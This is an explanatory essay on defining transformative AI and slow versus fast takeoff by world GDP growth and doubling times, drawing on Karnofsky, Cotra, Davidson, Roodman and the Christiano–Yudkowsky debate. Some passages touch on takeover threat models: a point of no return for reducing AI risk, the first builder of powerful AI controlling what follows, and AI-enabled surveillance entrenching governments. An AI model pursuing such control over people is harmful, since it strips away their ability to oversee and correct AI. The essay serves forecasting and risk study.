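# Defining transformative AI and slow takeoff by GDP growth, and what those definitions can miss

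## World output, its doubling times and why AI forecasters use them

Transformative AI is AI that brings a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. People who work on AI risk disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and how long a takeoff will last. To debate these questions, they need an observable sign of each event, and many have chosen economic growth. By one common definition, AI is transformative once it makes the world economy grow by about 20 or 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. By a common definition of slow takeoff, world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins.

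Forecasters needed a measure for takeoff in particular. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a short research note, lists the speeds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. But timing a takeoff requires a way to tell when it has occurred, and the note calls the usual criteria for this "generally ambiguous". World output at least gives forecasters a number to track.

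### What the number adds up

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, an introductory article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines final goods and services as those the end user buys. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it isn't counted separately because the loaf's price already covers it. GDP also excludes unpaid work. In Callen's example, a baker's loaf adds to GDP if a customer buys it, but not if the baker's own family eats it.

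Forecasters who set growth thresholds for AI mean growth in real output, which excludes changes in price. Suppose a country makes only bread, and sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 110 loaves at $2.20 the next. Nominal GDP, which uses each year's own prices, rises 21%, from $200 to $242. Real GDP rises only 10%, because there is 10% more bread. When there is more than one product, statisticians in essence average the growth in each product's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. If people spend 80% of their money on bread and 20% on haircuts, and the country produces 10% more bread but the same number of haircuts, real GDP grows by 8%.

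Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the sum of all countries' GDP. To add these up, economists convert currencies either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in each country. Poorer countries count for more under purchasing power parity because goods and services that can't be traded across borders tend to cost less there; Callen points out that a haircut costs more in New York than in Bishkek. The IMF weights world growth by purchasing power parity and the World Bank uses market rates, as the IMF (2007) explained, so they publish different figures for the same year. The World Bank (2026) puts world growth in 2025 at 2.9%. The IMF puts it at 3.5%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), with growth of 4.5% in emerging and developing economies and 2% in advanced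 ones. This 0.6-point gap matters a good deal to a finance ministry, but it makes little difference to a forecaster looking for annual growth of 30%.

### Growth rates as doubling times

Doubling times are easier to grasp than percentage growth rates. Output growing at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so at 3% a year it doubles in a little over 23 years (0.693 / 0.0296).

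| Growth a year | Years to double | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 230 | The world from 1500 to 1820 |
| 1.6% | about 44 | The world from 1820 to 1950 |
| 3% | about 23 | Roughly the current pace |
| 19% | 4 | A four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 | A common threshold for transformative AI |
| 100% | 1 | A one-year doubling |

The rates for past centuries come from Maddison's *The World Economy*, the standard compilation of historical GDP estimates, which also gives 3.9% a year for the boom between 1950 and 1998. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, goes further back and says that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 30% a year, and Davidson calls anything above that "explosive growth".

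*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimates world output, in 1990 dollars, at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output therefore doubled almost nine times in the nearly twelve thousand years up to 1820, and between six and seven times in the two centuries after it. The latest doubling took only from 2000 to 2019. At 30% growth a year, output would grow another hundredfold, as it did from 1820 to 2019, in less than eighteen years. At 100% a year, that would take under seven years.

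The old figures may be unreliable. Roodman's $1.6 billion is four million people multiplied by $400 a year, the income Maddison assumed for bare subsistence. An essay in the magazine Asterisk traces the estimates for the Roman Empire back to their evidence and finds only one wheat price for the whole of Egypt over about a century. The essay quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". Clark argued that the medieval figures were far too low, since English labourers in the 1440s seem to have earned several times subsistence. Maddison's successors have since replaced the British series.

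Errors of that size can invalidate comparisons within the pre-industrial past. If true incomes in 1440 were three times the estimate and the 1820 figure was right, annual growth between those dates was about 0.3 percentage points lower, a correction as large as Maddison's whole rate for the period. That correction is tiny next to 30% growth. The baseline of about 3%, which a growth threshold mainly depends on, comes from recent decades, for which the data are much better.

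Growth forecasts for the coming century depend on how much of the historical record they use. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and a forecaster who extends that trend predicts no growth explosion. Davidson found that economists leaned the same way in the most recent survey on growth to 2100. Every respondent thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average, though the survey gave them data only from 1900 on and didn't mention advanced AI.

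The full twelve thousand years, on the other hand, fit a curve that keeps getting steeper. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models that record. Output in the model becomes infinite, in a median year of 2047, whereas a reasonable expectation is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but takes the result as a hint that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. An earlier extrapolation gives reason for caution. Roodman recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, evidently tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

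### Haircuts and the average

A haircut takes a barber about half an hour, much as it did a century ago, while the labour that goes into a shirt has shrunk to a fraction of what it was. Barbers earn far more than their great-grandparents did all the same. They would leave for other work if they didn't, and so customers pay more for a haircut, relative to a shirt, than they used to. Hairdressing is an example of a stagnant sector: a part of the economy whose productivity grows slowly and whose share of spending rises as other things get cheaper. (Much the same thing explains Callen's price gap. The barber in New York is no quicker than the one in Bishkek, but could earn more doing something else.)

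Real growth is an average weighted by spending, so this shift affects the statistic. If AI systems made shirts and software almost free, people would buy somewhat more of them but spend less on them in total, since most people want only so many shirts. They would spend the savings on whatever had stayed expensive, which would then make up most of the average. Real GDP growth would increasingly track growth in services like haircuts, which can cap measured growth however productive everything else becomes.

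That outcome is uncertain. A robot that cut hair well would take hairdressing out of the stagnant sector, and the models in which Davidson finds explosive growth assume that machines can replace human labour very effectively. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many jobs remain hard to automate, as the barber's is now, and for how long.

### Why forecasters wanted an economic yardstick

Davidson studied growth because Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted a date for transformative AI to help it divide its money between causes. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast that put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Those are high probabilities for such a large claim, but economists could help check them because Cotra had defined transformative AI by its effect on world growth.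 If there were strong economic reasons to expect growth of 3% a year until 2100, the forecast had to be wrong. Davidson reviewed the growth models and concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain, so they didn't rule out Cotra's forecast. Economists could have said much less about a forecast that defined transformative AI by, say, human-level reasoning.

A definition based on reasoning would also have started an argument about what reasoning is. People who disagree about whether a chatbot understands anything can still agree on the GDP figures the World Bank publishes. The long record of world output, despite its faults, also shows the agricultural and industrial revolutions in the same units, which gives the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" some meaning.

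GDP is also compiled by offices that would do the same work if AI did not exist, whereas an AI company that announces a breakthrough has something to sell. Rich countries do this work on a large scale. According to Asterisk, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has 500 employees and $100 million a year, and it builds on surveys by the Census Bureau, which has over 4,000 employees and $1.6 billion. Some countries have far fewer resources, and in Zambia in 2010 a single person put together the national accounts. However, large economies make up most of world output, so a weak estimate for a small one barely changes the total.

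People can also check forecasts of world output against published figures. *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, concerns the first year in which real world output exceeds its highest previous level by 30%. The comparison with the previous peak is sensible because a rebound from a deep slump might otherwise qualify. In October 2025, the estimate from 114 forecasters was January 2055. They may be badly wrong, but people will be able to tell when the year comes, which is often not possible with forecasts about AI.

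Metaculus forecasters treat very capable AI and explosive economic growth as separate events. The question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) concerns the chance that world output grows by at least 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI appears. In October 2025, 174 forecasters put it at 58%, leaving a 42% chance of no such year. Presumably some of that 42% reflects the possibility that AI disappoints or that governments hold it back. Some may reflect the possibility that AI changes nearly everything without the change showing up in GDP, or that things go wrong before the growth can begin.

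The forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* applies Cotra's growth definition to Roodman's model and gets transformative AI in about 2037. The post argues that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point is reasonably likely to come several years before the growth does, though it could also come several years after. If it comes first, anyone waiting for the growth figures will learn of the danger too late to do much about it. Any growth-based definition therefore raises the question of whether the world could change dangerously while world output barely moves.

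## Transformative AI defined by a jump in world growth

The first definition of transformative AI, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), was AI that sets off a change at least as important as the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. It did not include a growth rate. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy needed a term for the kind of AI that would justify making AI risk a priority for grants, and he chose these revolutions as the standard because they stood out as permanent changes in the nature of civilisation.

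Because this left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
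- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-based technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

None of them requires output to grow. A government could use AI to read everything its citizens write, and so stay in power indefinitely, even if the country got no richer. Karnofsky thought AI might greatly increase surveillance by cutting the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, and that whether this counted as transformative would depend on how it played out. He did expect AI that could do most jobs to transform the economy, but the definition doesn't depend on that prediction.

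The jobs criterion concerns what AI can do, so researchers could in principle check it before any firm had bought the system, whereas the surveillance and weapons criterion depends on AI's effects on the world, which nobody could check until much later. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither the rough definition nor the detailed one strictly implies the other, though AI that met the detailed one would probably meet the rough one too.

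### How large a transition

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser writes that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other, including those after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the second and third industrial revolutions. AI that mattered only as much as electricity would fall well short of the first industrial revolution's effect.

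Muehlhauser also distinguished the arrival of transformative AI from its impact. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but according to a footnote, the impact itself might come later, as long as AI had made it more or less inevitable by then. Someone who waited for the impact to show up in statistics would date transformative AI later.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the confusion by splitting the term into three levels. At every level, the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change to a single domain, as nuclear weapons did to war. Plain transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of this would be a rise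 in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI could radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore use "radically transformative" for what Karnofsky called transformative, and their plain "transformative AI" refers to about the size of change that Muehlhauser wanted to exclude. As a result, two people can both predict transformative AI by 2035 and mean very different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set no growth rate for any level. They class surveillance and autonomous weapons as narrowly transformative, and think that wider use of existing AI might be enough to cause change at that level. They concede that the effects would be much broader if surveillance led to robust authoritarianism, or if autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between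 great powers.

### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

Ajeya Cotra quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution in the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who disagrees with the definition, quotes it in *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* along with the consequence Cotra drew, that if someone develops transformative AI in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. Even at the low end, growth of 20% a year would multiply output by 2.07 in four years, and growth of 30% would multiply it by 2.86.

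In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described the same change as a fall in the world economy's doubling time from 25 years to two and a half. This implies slightly more than a tenfold rise in the annual growth rate, from 2.8% to 32% rather than 28%. The difference hardly matters when the forecasts are so uncertain.

The choice of ten as the multiple matters more. On Maddison's estimates, the world economy grew about five times as fast between 1820 and 1950 as in the three centuries before, and it reached ten times the old rate only in the twentieth century. A forecaster who took the first 130 years of industrial growth as the standard would set the threshold for AI at about 16% a year, while one who took the whole period since 1820 could defend 30%. Both rates are so far above today's 3% that, if growth accelerated quickly, the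 choice would probably change the date of the milestone by a few years at most. But if growth levelled off at 16%, the world would meet the lower threshold and never reach the higher one.

Cotra wanted a definition that captured why such AI would matter without settling what it would be like. People disagree about whether it would be one program or many systems spread through the economy, and about whether a machine could love or have feelings. Filan replied that a definition that leaves out what the AI does might be too vague to work with. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback, and based the forecast on a more concrete target, a single trained model that would cause the acceleration if copies of it ran everywhere. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the computing power to train one.

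### Growth that happens and growth that could happen

Because Cotra assumes full adoption, whether an AI is transformative depends on the AI itself. Suppose a company finishes a transformative system in 2030, and other firms take ten years to reorganise their work around it. By Cotra's definition, transformative AI arrived in 2030, although world output might look quite ordinary for several years afterwards. In a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra said that developers might not use their systems for growth at all, and might seek a military advantage instead. Nobody would then observe the full growth that the AI could have produced.

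Davidson summarises Cotra's definition without the assumption, so transformative AI becomes AI that drives world output to grow at about 20–30% a year. Davidson's own threshold, explosive growth of more than 30% a year, defines an economic event rather than a kind of AI, though Davidson's review is about whether AI could cause it.

Leaving out the assumption affects how economists can check AI forecasts. Davidson's argument that 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI holds only if such AI must speed up growth. If AI only has to be capable of speeding up growth to count as transformative, the world could have it in 2050 and still grow at 3% because governments or owners held it back. Leaving out the assumption is fairly safe over a period as long as Davidson's, since people would have to leave an enormous source of wealth mostly unused for decades. It is much riskier for a forecast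 that ends in 2036, because ordinary delays in adoption could take up most of the forecast period.

If the definition assumes full adoption, nobody can simply look up whether an AI meets it. An economist would have to work out where the AI would be profitable, how far prices would fall as it spread, and what people would then buy. Even full adoption wouldn't guarantee very fast growth, because a stagnant sector could still limit it.

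### Lower, higher and moving thresholds

Some writers set the threshold relative to current growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as growth an order of magnitude faster than current rates. Ten times the World Bank's figure for 2025 is 29%, and ten times the IMF's is 35%. This threshold would fall to 20% if world growth slowed to 2% as populations aged, while Davidson's has the advantage of staying fixed at 30%.

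The first year in which world output doubles is a far stricter marker, since it requires growth of 100%. Paul Christiano uses it in a criterion for the speed of takeoff. An economy that grew at 30% a year for a decade would become almost fourteen times as large without ever doubling in a single year.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed a much lower figure. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* (2025), Nadella dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," Nadella said. Moments earlier, Nadella had given a looser target of 10% or 7%, with the developed world growing at 5% after inflation. Nadella also put growth in the developed world at about 2%, and perhaps zero after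 inflation, but the IMF's 2% figure for advanced economies is already adjusted for inflation.

Growth of 10% a year would double world output in a little over seven years. That rate is slightly more than three times the current one, so it's a smaller jump than Cotra had in mind. Nadella had a different purpose. When Patel asked what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold, Nadella answered that the wider economy had to benefit first, because otherwise companies would build data centres faster than customers could use them. That is a sensible test for an investor, and it has to rest on growth that has already happened. Someone worried about the misuse of AI has less reason to wait for that growth.

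### The world and its leading country

All these thresholds apply to world growth, but fast growth might well start in one place. Davidson distinguishes world growth from growth at the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier, and many forecast world growth by adding together growth in frontier output per person, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth.

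Suppose a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, begins to grow by 30% a year while everyone else continues at 3%. World growth immediately rises to just under 10%, close to Nadella's benchmark. It takes another seven years to reach 20%, the bottom of Cotra's range, and by then the leading country's economy is six times its original size. At purchasing power parity, which gives the United States only about 15% of world output, the delay is nearly ten years. Trade would probably spread some of the growth abroad and shorten the delay. Even so, one country could become overwhelmingly richer than its rivals, and able to buy far more military power, some years before world growth reached 20%.

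### Reading a date off the growth curve

If transformative AI is defined by growth, one can try to forecast its date from the historical record of growth. The model in Roodman (2026) has output becoming infinite in a median year of 2047. It fits the historical record closely, arguably too closely. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions for them, but only about a fifth should fall there if the model had the amount of randomness right. One possible reason is that the early figures, which historians had to reconstruct from very little evidence, are smoother than the real economy was.

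The model's curve runs to infinite output, so a forecaster has to choose an earlier point to count as transformative AI. In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo used a ruler to read dates off a graph from the 2020 version of the model. On the median path, output reaches ten times its 2019 level in about 2040, and the last doubling before that begins in about 2037, which is when transformative AI arrives by Cotra's definition. The graph also showed about a 20% chance of near-infinite output by 2040 and 10% by 2037. From these odds, Kokotajlo guessed a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 10% by 2027. Davidson's threshold of 30% growth gives a later date, since the same model has even odds of reaching it by 2043.

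Kokotajlo's 2037 is the year in which growth takes off on the graph. Cotra's definition uses the year in which someone develops the AI, which would have to be somewhat earlier because adoption takes time. Kokotajlo had larger doubts that suggested a later date. The economy grew faster than the model predicted before 1970 and more slowly afterwards, and in recent decades the model's date for infinite output has kept getting later. Kokotajlo suggested a median well after 2037 and a much wider range, and advised against using the model to predict transformative AI at all, because Cotra's method uses more relevant information.

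Another, more basic objection is that if AI causes the jump in growth, we can't use growth figures from before AI to predict when the jump will come. Roodman's data contain nothing about chips, algorithms or research budgets, and they would look the same up to the present whether transformative AI was two years away or fifty.

The best reply is that output has caused new technology as well as resulted from it. In the theory Davidson describes, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Past output is therefore some evidence about future inventions. But Davidson explains that this loop broke in about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and that growth at the frontier has been roughly constant since 1900. To restart the loop, something would have to do the work of the missing people, and advanced AI is the obvious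 candidate. An extrapolation that ends in explosive growth in 2047 therefore assumes that AI, or something like it, will arrive in time.

The curve is more useful for answering people who say that a tenfold acceleration would be unprecedented, as Kokotajlo recommends, because growth has risen tenfold more than once before. Cotra's method also has weaknesses. Cotra told Filan that the estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude. But new evidence about AI systems can narrow that range, whereas another year of 3% growth is consistent with almost any forecast.

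### An AI that the law keeps out of the office

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see in a hypothetical case where an AI can do all office work as well as people can, at no greater cost. Governments everywhere have banned it from most of that work, perhaps to protect jobs, and enforce the ban well. World output still grows at about 3% a year.

| Definition | Is this AI transformative? | What the answer depends on |
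|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough | Not yet | Whether a transition follows |
| Karnofsky, detailed | Probably | Whether office work earns over half of world wages |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Yes | Its potential for broad, irreversible change |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Perhaps | How extreme that change could be |
| Cotra, tenfold acceleration | Unclear | Whether "profitable" takes account of the ban |
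| Davidson, 30% growth | No | Actual growth in world output |
| World output doubles in a year | No | Actual growth in world output |
| Nadella, 10% growth | No | Actual growth in world output |

The ban makes no difference under Karnofsky's detailed definition, because the criterion about jobs concerns what AI can do. Office workers are probably a minority of the world's workers, since so many people farm, build, drive and sell. But they are relatively well paid, so their work could plausibly account for more than half of all wages.

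Cotra's definition is the hardest to apply. Cotra told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do what a remote worker does about as well, as quickly and as cheaply, would count as transformative. The AI in this example is very close to that, so on Cotra's view it could probably bring about the tenfold acceleration if firms were free to use it. But most uses are illegal, and a firm that expects to be fined or shut down won't find them profitable. If legal penalties count as costs, full adoption means adoption only in the few jobs the law leaves open, and the AI isn't transformative. A parliament could then make the same AI transformative by repealing the ban.

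It seems more natural to ignore the ban, because the point of assuming full adoption is to measure what the AI could do, and Cotra thought its full effect on growth might never appear. On this reading, the AI is transformative from the day it is finished. If it is finished in 2030 and governments lift the ban in 2040, Cotra's milestone falls in 2030 and Davidson's in the 2040s. Two forecasters using these different definitions would give dates more than ten years apart even if they agreed about every event.

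Davidson's date is the useful one for a finance ministry planning its budget, since tax revenue depends on what firms actually produce. It could be a poor guide for anyone concerned with political power. Governments often exempt security services from laws like the ban, and an AI that can do all office work can also read intercepted messages and write reports on the people who sent them. If such an AI gave a government lasting control over its population, it might well meet Karnofsky's surveillance criterion while the ban was still in force and the world economy was growing at 3%.

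## Slow takeoff defined by doubling times

If transformative AI is defined by 30% growth, it could arrive in the same year in two worlds that had very different decades beforehand. In one, AI has been changing the economy for some time, and growth has already passed 10% and 20%. In the other, the economy looks much as it does today until shortly before growth reaches 30%.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a doubling test to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before its first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. AI Impacts quotes the essay as predicting an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

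The four-year and one-year periods must not overlap. If they could, almost any growth explosion would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in a year has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same day, unless it was shrinking beforehand. If growth runs at 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% in successive years and then reaches 100%, output multiplies by 2.17 in the first four years, so takeoff is slow. If growth stays at 3% for four years and then jumps to 100%, output rises by only 13% before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast.

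Observers can call a takeoff slow once a four-year doubling has finished, but they can call it fast only after the world economy has doubled in a single year. If growth rises to 10% a year and stays there, they can never call it slow or fast.

The order of the doublings affects how people should prepare. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the debate over the essay, it would be obvious in a slow takeoff that a revolution was under way before the situation became desperate. Researchers could test AI systems slightly less capable than people, and governments would have time to get involved, but the outcome would depend on many competing companies and states, with nobody in control. In a fast takeoff, safety researchers would need their methods ready in advance, and whoever built the first very powerful AI might control what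 followed. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has more reason to work on government and corporate policy, and less reason to try to settle every technical detail beforehand.

### Why weaker AI should change the world first

Christiano thought the main disagreement was about the period before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On the fast view, as he described it, weaker systems matter somewhat, but growth then goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Christiano expected AI that could bring about 50% growth to come first, probably some years before AI that could bring about 100%. His basic argument runs as follows:

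1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would transform the world too, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. So the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed.

The first premise is hard to deny, since nearly every invention has a cruder predecessor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff, disputed the second in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that a predecessor can contain most of the technology and have almost none of the effect. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

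The argument also needs a premise about how much time separates the two AIs. A slightly worse AI could precede the better one by five years or by five days, and it could double the world economy only in the first case. Yudkowsky complained that the essay simply assumed the longer gap.

Christiano's answer, in Alexander's summary, is that sudden jumps happen where few people are trying. When Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo, which suddenly surpassed earlier Go software, Christiano replied that there hadn't been enough interest in AI to produce the intermediate improvements. If investors put trillions of dollars into AI, thousands of teams will look for every small profitable improvement, so a large one is less likely to go unnoticed until someone stumbles on it. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises as a field grows, but it doesn't rule out a breakthrough that nobody can reach through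 small profitable steps.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The objection that Christiano took most seriously comes from evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like a human's, yet chimpanzees have had almost no effect on the world. Alexander points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, whereas the second brought language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI develops in the same way, the slightly worse version that precedes a powerful AI could be like a chimpanzee and add almost nothing to world output.

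Alexander also converts the evolutionary gap between chimpanzees and humans into years of AI research, though he calls the comparison very forced. The two lineages split about seven million years ago, which is about 1.4% of the last 500 million years of evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI couldn't double the world economy in that time, so takeoff would be fast.

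Christiano replied that natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees survive and breed, rather than what would make them useful. Survival and breeding had little to do with science or technology, so a large improvement in technological ability could be within easy reach for millions of years without being selected for. AI companies, by contrast, want useful products. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant goods but neglects to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally opens one, but a firm that cared about profit would have done so at the start.

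Yudkowsky countered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain was general enough for them to build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small design change can produce a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might find such a change before their shallower systems have had time to spread through the economy.

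Christiano gives a good reason why the leap from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence for a similar leap in AI. But explaining away one jump doesn't show that progress will be gradual, and Yudkowsky is right that evolution at least shows that such changes in design are possible.

### When AI output triples every year

Even if AI progresses without any jumps, takeoff can be fast by the doubling test. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part can grow much faster than the rest yet be too small to affect the total until just before it takes over. In a comment on the post, Christiano used a simple model to show how fast the AI part would have to grow for this to happen.

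The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix human output at 1. Let AI output be a, and let it multiply by r each year. World output is 1 + a now and 1 + ra a year later. It doubles over that year if

1 + ra = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1/(r − 2).

The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI output reaches 1/(r − 2). The test compares world output at that moment with world output four years earlier, when AI output was smaller by a factor of r⁴.

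| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | World growth in each of the four years before | World output multiplies over those four years by | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.85 | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 1.98 | On the boundary |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1.1%, 11% | 1.13 | Fast |

If AI output triples each year while human output stays at 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Strictly, this falls just short of a slow takeoff, which requires AI output to grow by a factor of less than about 2.97 a year. But human output would presumably be growing too, as Christiano noted, and if it grew by 3% a year, the boundary would rise to about 3.2. If AI output only doubles each year, takeoff is slow, because human output grows more slowly and keeps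 world output from quite doubling in any year.

AI progress is equally smooth in every row. In the last row, AI output rises tenfold every year without any breakthrough, yet growth in world output goes from about 1% to 11% to 100% in successive years. Christiano's argument that a cruder AI comes before a better one holds in that world too, but the cruder AI is too small a part of the economy, for too short a time, to double world output.

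Converted into money, the rows look very different. In a world where people produce $100 trillion a year, AI that grows tenfold a year would produce just $1.25 billion four years before the one-year doubling begins. AI that triples each year would already produce $1.2 trillion at the same stage, and AI that grows two and a half times a year would produce $5.1 trillion. (Christiano's comment at one point calls this the "perfect complements" model, but it describes perfect substitutes.)

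### What would move the boundary

When he wrote the comment, Christiano believed that AI output was more than tripling each year, which would mean a fast takeoff if the model were right and the pace continued. But he expected several things to make takeoff considerably slower than the model implies.

The most important reason takeoff might be slow is complementarity, which means that people and AI systems may produce more together than they could in total apart. An AI that drafts contracts is worth more to a law firm that also has a lawyer to check them. One source of complementarity is that AI may learn to do short tasks much earlier than long ones, leaving people to manage projects that take months. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow.

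A small change to the model shows how much complementarity can matter. Suppose world output is (1 + √a)², which makes AI an imperfect substitute for people. If AI output triples each year, world output now quadruples in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Takeoff is fast only if AI output multiplies by more than about 5.6 each year. This formula assumes a lot of complementarity, because AI equal to the human workforce would quadruple world output instead of doubling it. One reader replied to Christiano that complementarity was low enough to ignore because full automation has such large advantages. If so, the threshold for fast takeoff returns to AI output tripling each year.

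The cost of AI development also slows progress. Research requires computers and large experiments as well as labour, so doubling the number of AI researchers wouldn't double the amount of research. Part of the growth in AI also came from rapidly rising investment, which is harder to multiply once companies already spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Christiano also saw reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up when AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched the work of billions. In the model, r would then rise over time. For example, if AI output multiplied by 2.5 each year until it reached a fifth of human output, and by ten each year after that, world output would double within about a year, after rising by less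 than a fifth over the previous four years. The takeoff would then be fast, even though it had been on course to be slow.

### Even odds, near the boundary

Christiano had earlier put the probability of a fast takeoff at 30%, and in the comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* he raised it to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary, where AI output grows only slightly too fast to pass the test. He had meanwhile become more doubtful of the most abrupt scenarios, which he gave less than 10%, so the increase was not a move towards Yudkowsky's view. Under the test, a world that just misses a four-year doubling counts as a fast takeoff, as does one where superintelligence appears overnight, although people in the first would have had several years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

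Christiano thought the most important unknown was how much revenue AGI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AGI. Christiano guessed that revenue was then in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year. If it started at $3 billion and tripled every year, it would pass $700 billion in five years and $6 trillion in seven. The doubling test is therefore closely tied to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Christiano suspected that people who found slow takeoff hard to imagine mostly expected transformative AI in the 2020s, while he thought the 2030s more likely.

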